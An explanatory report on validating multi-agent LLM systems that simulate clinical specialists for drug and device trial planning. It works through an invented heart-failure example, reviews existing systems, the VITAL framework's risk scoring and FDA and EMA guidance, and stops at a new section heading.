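# Multi-agent AI that simulates clinical specialties from care-pathway data for drug and device development: validation, errors and accountability

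## What these systems are and which decisions they would inform

Multi-agent AI for clinical development is software in which several programs, each built on a large language model (LLM, a model trained on text that produces text), divide a medical question between them and share their results. Some developers of drugs and medical devices want it to take over part of the work of advisory boards, consultants and in-house physicians, who study how patients with a disease fare under current treatment and advise on what to build, for whom, and how to test it. In a complete system, one program would take the role of a cardiologist and others those of an oncologist or a kidney specialist, all using the same data on treatment, medication use and insurance. Companies and universities have built parts of such a system, but nobody appears to have published a complete one with a validation, so anyone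 judging one must rely largely on evidence from related systems.

### Agents and simulated specialists

An agent is an LLM that has a goal, instructions and tools, and that plans and carries out several steps. The tools matter most because an LLM alone cannot query a hospital database or run a statistical test. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (Seal, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) sorts tools by function: perception tools fetch information from databases, computation tools run predictions and analyses, action tools operate equipment such as laboratory robots, and memory tools store findings for later steps. In the simplest design, the model picks a tool, reads the result, picks another, and stops when its output marks the task as complete. To answer a developer's question about patients, an agent mostly needs perception and computation tools. It writes a query, gets a count, and writes the next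 query based on that count.

A multi-agent system has several agents with different roles. Seal and colleagues describe a supervisor design, in which one agent divides the task and sends each part to a specialist agent, much as the head of a research team would, and a swarm design, in which every agent connects to every other. The supervisor design has two weaknesses. Every message passes through the supervisor and lengthens its working text, and a poor division of the task at the start spoils the work that follows. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) caution in *Agentic AI in medicine*, a review of 557 studies, that multi-agent designs are not inherently more reliable than single agents.

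A hand-off occurs when one agent passes a result to another agent or to a person. The trajectory is the complete record of a run, including its plans, searches, tool calls and messages. *VITAL* (2026), a validation framework for agents in drug development, covers validation of both the trajectory and the final output.

A simulated specialist is an agent set up to reason as a clinician of one specialty would. The set-up can be a single line of instruction, or it can include guidelines, past cases and access to patient records. ColaCare, one of the systems that *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) catalogues, runs several doctor agents under a supervising agent and combines structured health records with reasoning in text. Synthetic advisory boards are a related commercial product. IQVIA's *Data-Driven Decision Making Through Synthetic Advisory Boards* describes AI "digital twins" that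 the company configures to reflect different stakeholders, so that a client can question a simulated panel before or between meetings with a real one. IQVIA says the panel's value depends on good health data and on agents tuned for medical decisions. That condition is reasonable, and it means a buyer can learn very little from the label "cardiologist" on an agent.

### Four kinds of pathway data

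Clinical pathway data are linked records of what care is recommended, what was given, whether the patient took it and who paid. Guidelines and hospital protocols set out the recommended care. The term "standard of care" covers both this and the care clinicians usually give, and the two often differ. Health records show what clinicians usually give, through diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and notes. Adherence data, such as pharmacy refills, indicate how closely a patient takes a medicine as prescribed. Payment data include insurers' coverage rules and claims, which are the bills that providers and pharmacies send to insurers.

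Proponents want the four together because the useful information comes from the differences between them. Take a patient who should be on a second heart medicine and is not. The doctor may never have prescribed it, the patient may have collected it once and given up, or the insurer may have refused to pay. All three patients look the same in a table of current medicines, yet a company could help the first with a clearer trial result, the second with a tablet that is easier to take, and the third only with a lower price or better economic evidence. Another argument is that existing discovery agents rely mostly on curated academic repositories, company libraries and synthetic data, and a drug target found in such data may not fit real patients with their other diseases and treatment histories (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026, *AI agents in clinical practice*).

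### From a question to a recommendation

Suppose a company is developing a once-weekly tablet for heart failure, a condition in which the heart cannot keep up with the body's needs and fluid builds up, and an implantable sensor that measures pressure in the artery to the lungs. Before it spends money on a large trial, it has to establish which patients do badly on present treatment and why (the unmet need), and which of them to enrol. It must choose the comparator, which is the treatment the control group receives, and the endpoints, which are the outcomes the trial counts, such as deaths, hospital admissions or symptoms. It must also decide how often the sensor transmits, what reading triggers an alert, and who receives the alert at night. And it needs a view on coverage, because a product that works can still fail commercially if insurers will not pay for it. These choices affect one another.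 For example, enrolling only very sick patients may make a benefit easier to show but give insurers a reason to refuse coverage for everyone else.

Suppose the company asks, "Whom should the first large trial of the weekly tablet enrol?" The numbers in this example are invented. The supervisor agent splits the question into four. A guideline agent returns the daily medicines that cardiology guidelines recommend. A records agent searches 40,000 patients with heart failure and finds 10,000 who were hospitalised for it in the past year. An adherence agent checks pharmacy bills for those 10,000 and reports that 3,000 had tablets available on fewer than 80% of days. A coverage agent searches five insurers' policies and finds that four require a comparison with cheap generic tablets before paying for a new one.

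The simulated cardiologist uses all this to recommend enrolling recently admitted patients who often miss their daily tablets, comparing the weekly tablet with the daily ones, and counting readmissions over 12 months. A reviewer agent checks the diagnosis codes and citations, then passes the recommendation to the company's medical director. The recommendation reads well, the group is large enough, the reasoning is plausible, and the comparator suits the insurers.

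Now suppose that 1,200 of the 3,000 (again invented) had paid cash for their generic tablets, so no insurer received a bill. They took their medicine every day, but the adherence agent counted them as missing it. The company uses the same rule in its enrolment criteria, and two in five participants turn out not to have the problem a weekly tablet is meant to solve. Four years later the trial shows no clear benefit. The company cannot easily tell whether the tablet failed or the trial enrolled the wrong people, and nothing prompted the later agents to recheck the adherence agent's count.

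### Why advising a developer differs from advising a doctor

Much of the research on medical agents is aimed at clinicians treating individual patients rather than at drug and device developers. For example, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* evaluated MIRA, an agent that makes decisions about single patients, by comparing each drug it prescribed for each patient with the relevant guideline. MIRA's adherence was 35 percentage points higher than that of board-certified physicians. Following a guideline doesn't prove that the patients would have done better, but the guideline is at least a standard that exists when the decision is made. No guideline specifies the right trial population for a drug that is not yet on the market, and the comparator must still be appropriate when the trial reports, by which time standard practice may have changed.

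Feedback is slower as well. A doctor who acts on bad advice may see a worrying blood test within days and change course, but a developer has to wait for the trial. Buntz (2026), in *The startup QuantHealth claims it can predict how any patient will respond*, reports that learning a late-stage trial had the wrong patients, endpoint or competitor takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Emirates 24/7's *Can AI predict drug trial failures before they happen?* reports that the industry spends some $140 billion a year on human testing and that regulators approve only around 12% of drug candidates. Those figures are the best argument for building these systems, since even a modest improvement in the choice of trials would be worth a great deal. But one confident mistake by such a system could also waste years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

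Statisticians, ethics committees and regulators all read a trial plan, and an enrolment rule suggested by an agent does not harm patients immediately. These reviewers see the finished protocol and its justification, but rarely the database query behind it. They will miss some errors entirely. If the system advises against a product that would have worked, no trial takes place and no result contradicts the advice. Patients excluded by the criteria produce no trial data either, so the system can keep excluding them for years for the same mistaken reasons.

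### An early simulation, and what it assumed

Before LLMs existed, Bennett and Hauser (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Simulating Clinical Decision-Making*, aimed to build both a simulation for testing health policies and the basis of an AI that could "think like a doctor". They used the health records and treatment costs of 5,807 outpatients, most with major depression, at Centerstone, an American mental-health provider. In each simulation, a physician agent treated 500 patient agents and decided after each weekly session whether to continue or stop treatment, up to a maximum of eight sessions.

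The physician agent could not observe a patient's true state, and in about 30% of the real data the clinician had made a decision without a current score on the outcome questionnaire. So the agent held a belief, a set of probabilities over five states from strong deterioration to strong improvement, and updated it with the rule

b′(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s),

where b(s) is the present probability of state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving from s to s′ after action a, and the sum runs over all present states. When a new score came in, Bayes' rule adjusted the result. The program then searched forward through the possible courses of treatment and response to the eighth session, and took the action with the lowest expected cost per point of improvement. For patients who gained at least one point, this was simply the total cost divided by the number of points gained.

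With missing scores included, the best-performing method cost about $189 per point. Treating everybody for all eight sessions, the study's stand-in for fee-for-service medicine, cost $497 per point. The average patient under the AI's policy had 4.1 sessions and gained 5.59 points, about 18% more than the 4.73 points gained with eight sessions. The abstract lists a 30–35% increase in outcomes alongside the $189, but in the main results the runs with gains that large weighted outcomes more heavily and cost roughly $220 to $250 per point.

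No patient received any of this advice. The clinic's records ended when a patient left treatment, so Bennett and Hauser assumed that untreated patients would, on average, stay as they were. This assumption matters a great deal because the policy saves money by stopping treatment early. If patients relapse after session four, the saving shrinks or disappears, and the simulation cannot show this. They compared their eight-session policy with the clinic's actual averages (about $540 per point, 4.4 points gained, 7.1 sessions) and found a rough match. This supports their model of usual care but does not test the AI's alternative. Current systems handle language far better and have far more data, but they run the same risk whenever a developer tests them inside a model built from their own records.

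### The nearest systems in use

The working system most similar to the heart-failure company's adviser comes from IQVIA, which sells health data and research services to drug makers. Filippoupolitis, Pullagurla and colleagues presented it in *Transforming Patient Journeys With Agentic AI* at the November 2025 European meeting of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. In this industry, a patient journey is a study of how people with a disease move through care. Companies use it to find unmet needs and gaps in treatment, and to define and size a target population. IQVIA had already automated part of the work, but it still took several teams and hand-offs across time zones.

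In the new version, one agent reads the statement of work and extracts the scope of the project. Another builds the market definition from standardised clinical codes, which in practice determines who counts as a patient. Others run the data pipelines and produce the documents for the client. A reviewer agent acts as a clinical expert and grades the outputs by the "LLM-as-a-judge" method, in which one language model scores another's output. Human experts can check and intervene at any stage. The company tried the system in multiple client projects on its own administrative claims data, and reports that delivery time fell by at least 30%.

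That 30% figure measures speed, and a patient journey built on the wrong code list could be produced just as quickly. The abstract does not report an error rate, the number of projects, how often the reviewer agent agreed with human clinicians, or a comparison with journeys that human teams drew up from the same claims data. All six authors work for IQVIA and are describing its product. Their evidence supports only the conclusion that the system is probably quicker than the old workflow, although they call it trustworthy.

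Other teams have each worked on one part of the developer's problem. *Integrating Agentic AI With LLM Workflows for Cohort Comparison in Healthcare Analytics* uses claims and prescriptions to test statistically how two groups of patients differ, then has an LLM write up the differences with support from the literature. *Agent-Atom-Gradient*, whose authors include staff of Pfizer, Takeda and Teva, deals with the best order of treatments in ulcerative colitis and chronic lung disease. ConcertAI's *A multi-agent AI system integrating real-world data and competitive intelligence* covers eligibility criteria. EmulatRx, described in Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design*, re-runs past trials on patient data.

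Multi-agent systems also simulate decisions about coverage. Many countries have a health technology assessment (HTA) body that advises whether the public system should pay for a treatment. In *Multi-Agent Generative AI to Simulate Sponsor-HTA Interactions During Reimbursement Processes*, agents take the roles of the clinical, economic and patient reviewers at such a body. The developers gave them the evidence that a company had submitted to NICE, the English body, on a treatment for advanced kidney cancer. The agents produced 40 clarification questions, which experts reviewed for relevance and accuracy. Using a real submission makes this a sensible test. *Developing a Proof-of-Concept Workflow Combining AI-Driven HTA Committee Simulation* instead uses a hypothetical therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, so its results can't be compared with a real verdict.

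| System | Question it addresses | Data its developers name |
|---|---|---|
| Filippoupolitis and colleagues (IQVIA) | Who the patients are and how they move through care | Administrative claims |
| *Integrating Agentic AI With LLM Workflows for Cohort Comparison in Healthcare Analytics* | How patient groups differ | Claims and prescriptions |
| *Agent-Atom-Gradient* | Which treatment should follow which | Real-world evidence on treatment |
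| ConcertAI | Who may enter a trial | Real-world data on usual care; a trial registry |
| Weill Cornell Medicine (EmulatRx) | Whom a trial should include | Patient records |
| *Multi-Agent Generative AI to Simulate Sponsor-HTA Interactions During Reimbursement Processes* | What a public payer will query | The company's submitted evidence |
| Bennett and Hauser | When to stop treatment | Health records and costs |

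Medication adherence is the hardest of the four kinds to find. It can be estimated from claims and prescriptions, as in the invented example, but with the weakness shown there. Bennett and Hauser mention patients who do not take their medicine only as something a fuller version of their model might capture. Devices are also nearly absent. The only link found is an announcement by the chip maker NVIDIA that IQVIA will offer supervisor-style agents to its drug, biotech and medical-device customers. It concerns workflow in general and includes nothing about choosing a device's features.

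Searches of arXiv, PubMed, news and the open web found no published system that combines all four kinds of data and reports a validation. Two patent queries returned no patent texts, and none of the searches named individual device makers. A company may well have such a system in private or in a patent, but outsiders would have no published test by which to judge it.

### The case for something larger

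The most ambitious argument for an integrated system is *Clinical Trials as Continuously Learning Systems*, a white paper by Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. She attributes trial failures to companies treating biological, operational, regulatory and competitive uncertainties as separate problems at separate times, although these uncertainties affect one another. Companies then discover the combinations that cause a trial to fail only after they have spent the money and enrolled the patients. She proposes specialised agents for each perspective, working over shared "causal digital twins", which are computer models of patients, trial populations and the development environment that can represent what would happen under a different choice. The agents would disagree in a structured and auditable way, exposing fragile assumptions early. The system would keep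 learning throughout development.

The diagnosis is persuasive and fits the heart-failure example, in which a mistake about pharmacy bills led to a mistake about enrolment because nobody looked at the two together. The remedy is harder to assess. Agents that argue over a shared model can find conflicts between their own readings of it, but if the model labels the wrong patients as non-adherent, they may all agree on a wrong conclusion. Van der Schaar asks for interpretable models with explicit assumptions partly so that people can inspect them, which would help. Her paper sets out a vision for several professions to build together, and evidence that such a system picks better trials would have to come later.

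There is still very little of that later evidence for medical agents in general. Fan and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2022 and July 2026 and ranked them on a scale from fixed benchmarks, through simulated workflows, retrospective patient data and external evaluation, to prospective use in working clinics. Most of the studies relied on benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data or small expert panels. A short narrative review by Ardic (2026) also finds relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice. Xu and colleagues grade the agents in their evidence map from E0, no peer-reviewed evaluation, to E3, a randomised or similar study that shows an effect on outcomes patients care about. Of the 29 agents they list, 20 are graded E0 and nine are graded E1, the grade for early observation or simulation. None reaches E2, the first grade that requires a prospective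 study in clinical workflow, and some of the nine E1 grades rest on vendor or press claims.

The evidence for the systems that would advise developers is even thinner than this record. Fan and colleagues excluded conference abstracts and posters from their count, and IQVIA's patient-journey system appeared as a conference abstract.

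## Fixing the permitted use and the evidence it requires

Because so little evidence has been published, the heart-failure company would have to test its own system, and it cannot design a test before it has written down what the system is for. That document, called the context of use, states which question the system may help to answer, for whom, from which data and within which limits. The same agents might count hospital admissions well and choose comparators badly, so a buyer learns very little from a seller's claim that a system is "validated" without knowing for which use.

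### Writing a context of use

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how companies should justify AI-produced evidence about drugs. In its hypothetical example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor, the company legally responsible for the trial, now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home.

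FDA first asks who can safely skip the hospital stay. It then states the model's role (to sort participants into low and high risk from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values) and its scope (its output is the only basis for the decision). The scope matters most here because if a doctor also assessed each participant independently, the context of use would change and the model would pose less risk.

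An agent can act as well as predict, so *VITAL*, the validation framework for agents in drug development, expands the statement to include the intended users, the permitted data sources, the neighbouring computer systems, the decisions that the output influences, the actions the system may not take, the points at which it must hand over to a person, and the company's assumptions about human oversight.

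Here is a bad context of use for the heart-failure company:

> The system uses real-world data to provide specialist insight across our heart-failure portfolio, with appropriate human oversight.

No system could fail this. Any fluent answer counts as insight. "Real-world data" covers any data collected in routine care and billing, including pharmacy claims with the cash purchases missing. The portfolio includes both the weekly tablet and the pressure sensor, and "appropriate oversight" could mean a director who reads the last page. A usable version might look like this, with all details and numbers invented:

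| Part of the statement | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Among adults discharged from US hospitals after an admission for heart failure, which groups miss their daily tablets often enough to be candidates for the first large trial of the weekly tablet? |
| Users | The medical director and the trial's statistician |
| Data | Health records from two named hospital groups, joined to claims from five named insurers, January 2023 to June 2026 |
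| Output | Up to three candidate enrolment rules, each with the number of patients, the database query behind it and the strongest reason against it |
| Other evidence | A pharmacist checks the medicine histories of 200 patients, drawn at random from those the system counts as missing tablets |
| Prohibited | Choosing the final rule, editing the protocol, contacting hospitals or patients, predicting the tablet's effect, answering questions about the sensor |
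| Hand over to a person | When more than 10% of a group has no pharmacy record, or when two agents report counts more than 5% apart |

The pharmacist's check would have caught the earlier mistake over cash purchases, which affected two in five of the patients labelled as missing tablets. A random sample of 200 patients with that label would include about 80 affected by the mistake on average, and almost certainly more than 60. One person could do the check in a few days, but nothing in the bad version would prompt anyone to do it.

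The narrow statement above lets the agents consider enrolment but not its effects on endpoints or insurance coverage. The company could write a broader one that lets the system weigh a clearer benefit against a smaller market, but it would then have to test how well the system does this, and no patient record contains the right weights. Starting narrow and adding questions one at a time is slower, but each addition comes with a feasible test. The sensor's alert threshold would need its own statement, because testing the system on missed tablets doesn't show how well it handles pressure readings.

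### A framework for agents in drug development

*VITAL* (Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence) is a method for turning a context of use into a list of tests and records. Staff at AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA wrote the November 2026 preprint with a researcher at the University of California, Irvine. AstraZeneca supported the work.

The team read 113 sources, including 72 peer-reviewed papers and 15 regulations or standards, compared existing rules domain by domain, and interviewed 18 experts for 30 to 45 minutes each between January and March 2026. The experts worked in drug development, life sciences, clinical-research services and AI computing. Judging by the roles listed, none represented a regulator, an insurer or patients, so the framework mostly reflects the views of people who build and use such systems. The experts agreed that neither checking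 isolated outputs nor any single benchmark is enough, and that the amount of evidence should rise with the risk.

A context of use for an agent has to specify the limits of its autonomy and the points where a person must approve its next step, but the literature has hardly addressed either. Of the 113 sources reviewed, only five discuss these limits and approval points, and only 40 discuss how several agents divide up work. By comparison, 98 discuss models whose behaviour drifts or changes over time, and 57 discuss invented facts.

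The comparison of rules similarly showed that existing standards cover intended use, risk classification, data governance and change control fairly well. They give little guidance on which tools an agent may use, how to secure hand-offs between agents, or how to reconstruct what an agent did. Traditional validation of computer systems checks that a given input returns the expected output. This suits a dose calculator, but an agent may take a different, equally acceptable route each time it runs.

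*VITAL* has four layers. In the first, the company writes the context of use and scores the risk. In the second, before testing any behaviour, it puts in place eight kinds of control, which cover governance, data, limits on the agents, the testing strategy, traceability, monitoring, suppliers and auditability. For the heart-failure company, this would include giving the records agent read-only access and listing the databases it may query. In the third, the company tests five aspects of behaviour: planning, tool use, information retrieval, coordination between agents, and interaction with people. The fourth layer is the written record, which has ten categories of evidence.

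Ten categories can easily fill a thousand pages that nobody reads, so the developers propose adding a short decision record on top. It lists the few claims that must be true for the approval to stand, the evidence that swayed the decision, the evidence against it, and the findings that would reopen it. For the heart-failure company, one such claim would be that insurers' bills capture nearly all the tablets these patients obtain. Anyone who later learned that many patients buy cheap generics for cash would know at once that the approval had lapsed.

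Companies may reuse evidence from elsewhere if it meets four conditions. The earlier test must have covered a similar use, and the system tested must have had the same model, data sources, tools and permissions. Nothing important can have changed since the test, and the result must support a specific claim. A vendor's score for last year's model on medical exam questions would fail at least three of these conditions.

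### The risk score

The score begins with a base level, A, from a ladder of ten.

| Level (A) | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves information | Searches a protocol |
| 2 | Summarises without judging | Extracts the visit schedule |
| 3 | Points out patterns without ranking them | Notes that visits involve many procedures |
| 4 | Applies fixed rules | Grades feasibility against set thresholds |
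| 5 | Recommends, and a person decides | Ranks candidate endpoints |
| 6 | Recommends after weighing several changing signals | Ranks hospitals by staffing and competing trials |
| 7 | Carries out pre-approved actions | Sends follow-up messages to hospitals |
| 8 | Plans and carries out steps towards a goal | Works through open findings from trial monitoring |
| 9 | Balances competing goals | Trades speed of enrolment against quality |
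| 10 | Changes its own decision rules over time | Updates its own feasibility scoring |

A use that falls between two neighbouring levels can take a half-step, such as 5.5. The company then multiplies A by three factors:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

| Factor | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Partly reversible | Difficult to reverse | not used |
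| Transparency | Transparent | Partly explainable | Hard to explain or contest | not used |
| Patient impact | None plausible | Indirect | Affects who is eligible | Direct care or safety-critical action |

A score below 5 is Low, from 5 to under 10 is Moderate, from 10 to under 20 is High, from 20 to under 35 is Very High, and above 35 is Critical. Some uses have a minimum category regardless of their score. A use that affects patient eligibility is at least High. A use that involves direct care or a safety-critical action is at least Very High, and it is Critical if the base level is 7 or more.

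Two rules stop a company from underrating its own risk. First, the base level must reflect what the agents could do if a control failed, as well as what their instructions permit. If the records agent's login can also edit the trial protocol, the level goes up even if nobody told the agent to edit anything. Second, the company must score the risk before counting any safeguards. It can't lower the score by adding a human reviewer, because *VITAL* treats human review as another control that needs testing.

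The developers added the minimum categories because low autonomy or plenty of human oversight can make a use look safer than it is. An agent that only looks up eligibility criteria would score 1 × 1 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, which is Low, but the rule raises it to High, which can seem excessive. The scoring is more lenient at the top of the scale, where the highest possible score without direct care or a safety-critical action is 10 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75. A system that designs trials can therefore never be rated Critical, however opaque and autonomous it is, although a badly designed trial can waste the participation of thousands of people.

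### Four applications, and the heart-failure system

The developers applied the method to four uses. The first is treatment-landscape analysis, in which a planning agent turns a research question into a patient group, runs statistics on read-only data and writes a report with code that others can rerun. People approve the question, the group, the plan and the report. The second is site selection, in which agents read a protocol and rank hospitals and countries. Both exist at AstraZeneca. The other two are illustrations. In enrolment rescue, agents look for why a trial is recruiting too slowly and suggest remedies. In trial-design trade-offs, agents compare designs on statistical power, endpoints, eligibility, cost and participant burden.

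If the company asks the heart-failure system which patients to enrol but leaves the choice to its staff, the system is an adviser at level 6. Reversibility is 1.25, because the company can change an enrolment rule easily until the trial opens but only with difficulty afterwards. Transparency is 1.5, because the advice passes through a chain of agents whose combined reasoning is hard to contest. Patient impact is 1.5, because the advice concerns eligibility. The score is 6 × 1.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 16.9, which is rated High.

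If the company instead asks for the best trial design overall, the system has to weigh the chance of a clear result against cost, insurers' demands and the burden on patients. That puts it at level 9, and the score becomes 9 × 1.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 25.3, or Very High. The context of use deserves careful wording because the company's request alone can change the score, even if the agents and data are identical.

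*VITAL* also tests how much its own scores depend on the multipliers. An expanded set raises 1.25 to 1.35 and 1.5 to 1.55. A compressed set lowers the same two multipliers to 1.1 and 1.25, and cuts the direct-care multiplier from 3.0 to 2.0. The last two rows below show the results of applying these sets to the heart-failure system.

| Use | Standard multipliers | Expanded | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
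| Treatment-landscape analysis | 8 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 10.0, High | 10.8, High | 8.8, Moderate |
| Site selection | 5.5 × 1.0 × 1.25 × 1.0 = 6.9, Moderate | 7.4, Moderate | 6.1, Moderate |
| Enrolment rescue | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7, High | 14.8, High | 8.0, Moderate |
| Trial-design trade-offs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4, Very High | 33.5, Very High | 17.6, High |
| Heart-failure system as adviser | 6 × 1.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 16.9, High | 19.5, High | 10.3, High |
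| Heart-failure system balancing goals | 9 × 1.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 25.3, Very High | 29.2, Very High | 15.5, High |

The category determines how deep the testing goes, and developers choose what to test based on the use. For treatment-landscape analysis, they would compare the agents' patient groups with reference definitions, repeat the runs, rerun the code, and feed in malformed or missing data. For trial-design trade-offs, they would verify the calculation tools independently, vary the assumptions, and check whether the system presents one design as the best when the ranking depends on how much someone values speed over cost. The heart-failure company would need the first group of tests for the adviser and both groups for the broader version.

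### How much weight the score can bear

*VITAL*'s developers describe the numbers as illustrative and not derived from data. Under the compressed multipliers, three of their four applications change category, and treatment-landscape analysis and enrolment rescue swap places in the ranking. Only the top and bottom places stay the same throughout. The developers also acknowledge that the factors may interact in ways that multiplying fixed values misses. For example, an opaque recommendation probably matters more when the resulting action is hard to undo.

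They recommend that each organisation set its own multipliers and thresholds. This is sensible because little supports the present ones, but it also allows a company to choose values that put its system in a category that requires less evidence. Anyone reviewing a company's score should ask for the multipliers and the date the company fixed them. The minimum categories give some protection. The heart-failure adviser scores 10.3 under the compressed set, which is just enough to stay High, but it would remain High at any score because it affects eligibility.

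The base level is also open to argument, even in the developers' own examples. They put treatment-landscape analysis at level 8 because a planner breaks the task into steps and runs them across several components. Site selection also has an agent that directs several components, but they put it at 5.5 because the system takes no further action by itself. The landscape system doesn't either. Two careful assessors could easily reach different categories for the same system. If one treated the heart-failure adviser like the landscape system, its score would be 8 × 1.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 22.5, which is Very High. Keeping level 6 but rating an enrolment rule as difficult to reverse gives 20.3, also Very High.

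The four applications demonstrate the classification but do not measure how well any system performs. The preprint describes the two AstraZeneca systems in general terms, without code or datasets, and does not report how often either gets a patient group or a hospital ranking right. It names kinds of error that a plausible final answer can hide but does not give their rates. The score of 6.9 for site selection means that it needs less evidence than trial design, but does not measure how good AstraZeneca's site rankings are.

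The developers plan to evaluate the framework over 12 to 18 months on three to five systems at AstraZeneca, IQVIA and possibly elsewhere. They want to learn whether independent assessors assign the same category, how long a decision takes compared with current practice, and what share of pre-specified failures the tests detect. They also suggest deliberately altering a system, without telling the assessors whether the change should matter, and checking whether the category changes when it should, which would be a strong test. For now, the score is most useful for revealing disagreements early, because two colleagues who give the same system 6 and 9 learn that they disagree about its purpose.

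### What FDA asks of AI evidence about drugs

A company can choose whether to use VITAL, but it has less freedom once AI output supports a claim to a regulator. FDA's draft sets out seven steps for such cases. The company defines the question, defines the context of use, assesses the model's risk, plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from it, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

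Risk in this scheme has two parts. Model influence is how much the AI's evidence counts relative to other evidence on the same question. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be. In the example of the drug with the dangerous reaction, both are high, so the risk is high. FDA's other example is a camera system that checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch by other means, which lowers the camera system's influence, so the overall risk is medium.

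FDA therefore counts independent evidence while rating the risk, whereas *VITAL*'s developers rate the risk first and count controls afterwards. Under FDA's approach, the pharmacist who checks 200 medicine histories would lower the influence of the heart-failure system because she brings facts the agents did not have. A medical director who only reads the finished recommendation would do little to lower it, because everything he knows about those patients came from the agents.

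FDA asks for more evidence when the risk is higher. For a high-risk model, it may ask for the design, the training data, the reasons for choosing them and the full test results. The data must be relevant, with the necessary variables and enough representative patients, and reliable, which FDA defines as accurate, complete and traceable. Pharmacy claims that omit cash purchases, for example, are incomplete. The test data should be independent of the data used to build the model, for instance by coming from a different trial or health system. Performance figures need confidence intervals. If a person works with the model, the evaluation should test the two together rather than the model alone.

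Some of FDA's draft fits an LLM-based system poorly. The measures it suggests, such as sensitivity and specificity, suit a model that sorts patients into groups, but a recommendation about trial design is not a yes-or-no answer. FDA also asks companies that build on a pre-trained model to specify the data behind it, which a drug company using a commercial LLM may well be unable to do. The draft doesn't specifically address agents passing work to one another. *VITAL* compared standards and found this gap across the field.

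If the evidence falls short, the company can add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, or change the modelling approach. It can also narrow the context of use or give it up. FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it before they begin testing, and the draft lists several routes for this, including programmes for AI in trial design.

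FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) may never be finalised in its current form. A US government listing still labelled it a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal duties. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as its contact for drugs, said it was unclear who now led and governed the work across the agency. A company should check the draft's current status before relying on it. It should search for both "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence", the term FDA (2026) now uses instead, following an executive order.

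### The joint principles with Europe

FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten shared principles of good AI practice in January 2026. EMA (2026) describes them as broad guidance on using AI to generate and monitor evidence in every phase of a medicine's life, from early research to safety monitoring. Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* lists a risk-based approach, adherence to relevant standards and a clear context of use among them. Another law firm's summary, ArentFox Schiff's *Model Behavior*, notes that they apply to software and data vendors and contract research organisations as well as to sponsors. So the firm that sells the heart-failure company its agents, or its claims data, can't leave validation entirely to the customer.

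The principles are too general to specify what to test. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* notes that they are not formal guidance for industry, though they indicate the direction of future guidance. The European Union's AI law does not supply the missing detail either, because most uses of AI in developing medicines will fall outside its requirements for high-risk systems, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). The principles do establish that both the FDA and the EMA expect a clear context of use, and a company that cannot provide one will have trouble with either agency.

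### Real-world evidence for the sensor

The pressure sensor is a medical device, and FDA has final guidance for devices on real-world evidence, which is what a company concludes from real-world data. *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025), which replaced a 2017 version, is meant to clarify how the agency judges whether such data are good enough for its decisions. IPN's *Final guidance on using Real-World Evidence (RWE)* summarises what a company has to supply, including a study protocol and an assessment of the data's relevance and reliability.

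The biggest change is that, for certain device submissions, FDA will now consider real-world evidence without always requiring identifiable patient records. It used to require that applications with such evidence include confidential information on individual patients, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Many registries and claims databases could not meet this requirement because they hold only de-identified records. Marty Makary, FDA's commissioner at the time, argued that the old rule had delayed treatments by keeping large cancer and cystic fibrosis registries out of use.

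FDA might treat the heart-failure company's joined dataset differently for each product. The company might be able to support the sensor's application with de-identified claims, but it could not assume the same for the tablet, because FDA has said only that it intends to consider a similar change for drugs, according to Morgan Lewis (2026).

Wider access makes more data usable but doesn't make it more accurate. A claims database misses cash purchases whether or not it includes patients' names, and the lack of identities makes it harder for an outsider to trace a suspicious patient entry back to the original record. Orrick's *FDA Removes Significant Barrier to Using Real-World Evidence in Product Submissions* (2025) says that reviewers will judge the strength and suitability of the evidence case by case. The company should expect questions about how complete its claims data are, and it will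 need to answer them for itself beforehand.

In August 2026, FDA published a separate discussion paper on devices that contain generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images, and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). It would affect the company if the sensor's own software used an LLM to interpret readings, but it does not cover agents that help plan the trial. Its ideas are still useful for comparison. As Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) explains, the paper rates risk by how independently the software acts and by what happens if somebody relies on a wrong output. These two axes resemble VITAL's base level and its patient-impact factor. The paper also raises the possibility of testing such devices somewhat as medicine tests its clinicians, with benchmarks of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by confirmation under clinical conditions. FDA did not adopt any of these ideas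 by publishing the paper, which poses 26 questions for comment.

### When planning turns into evidence

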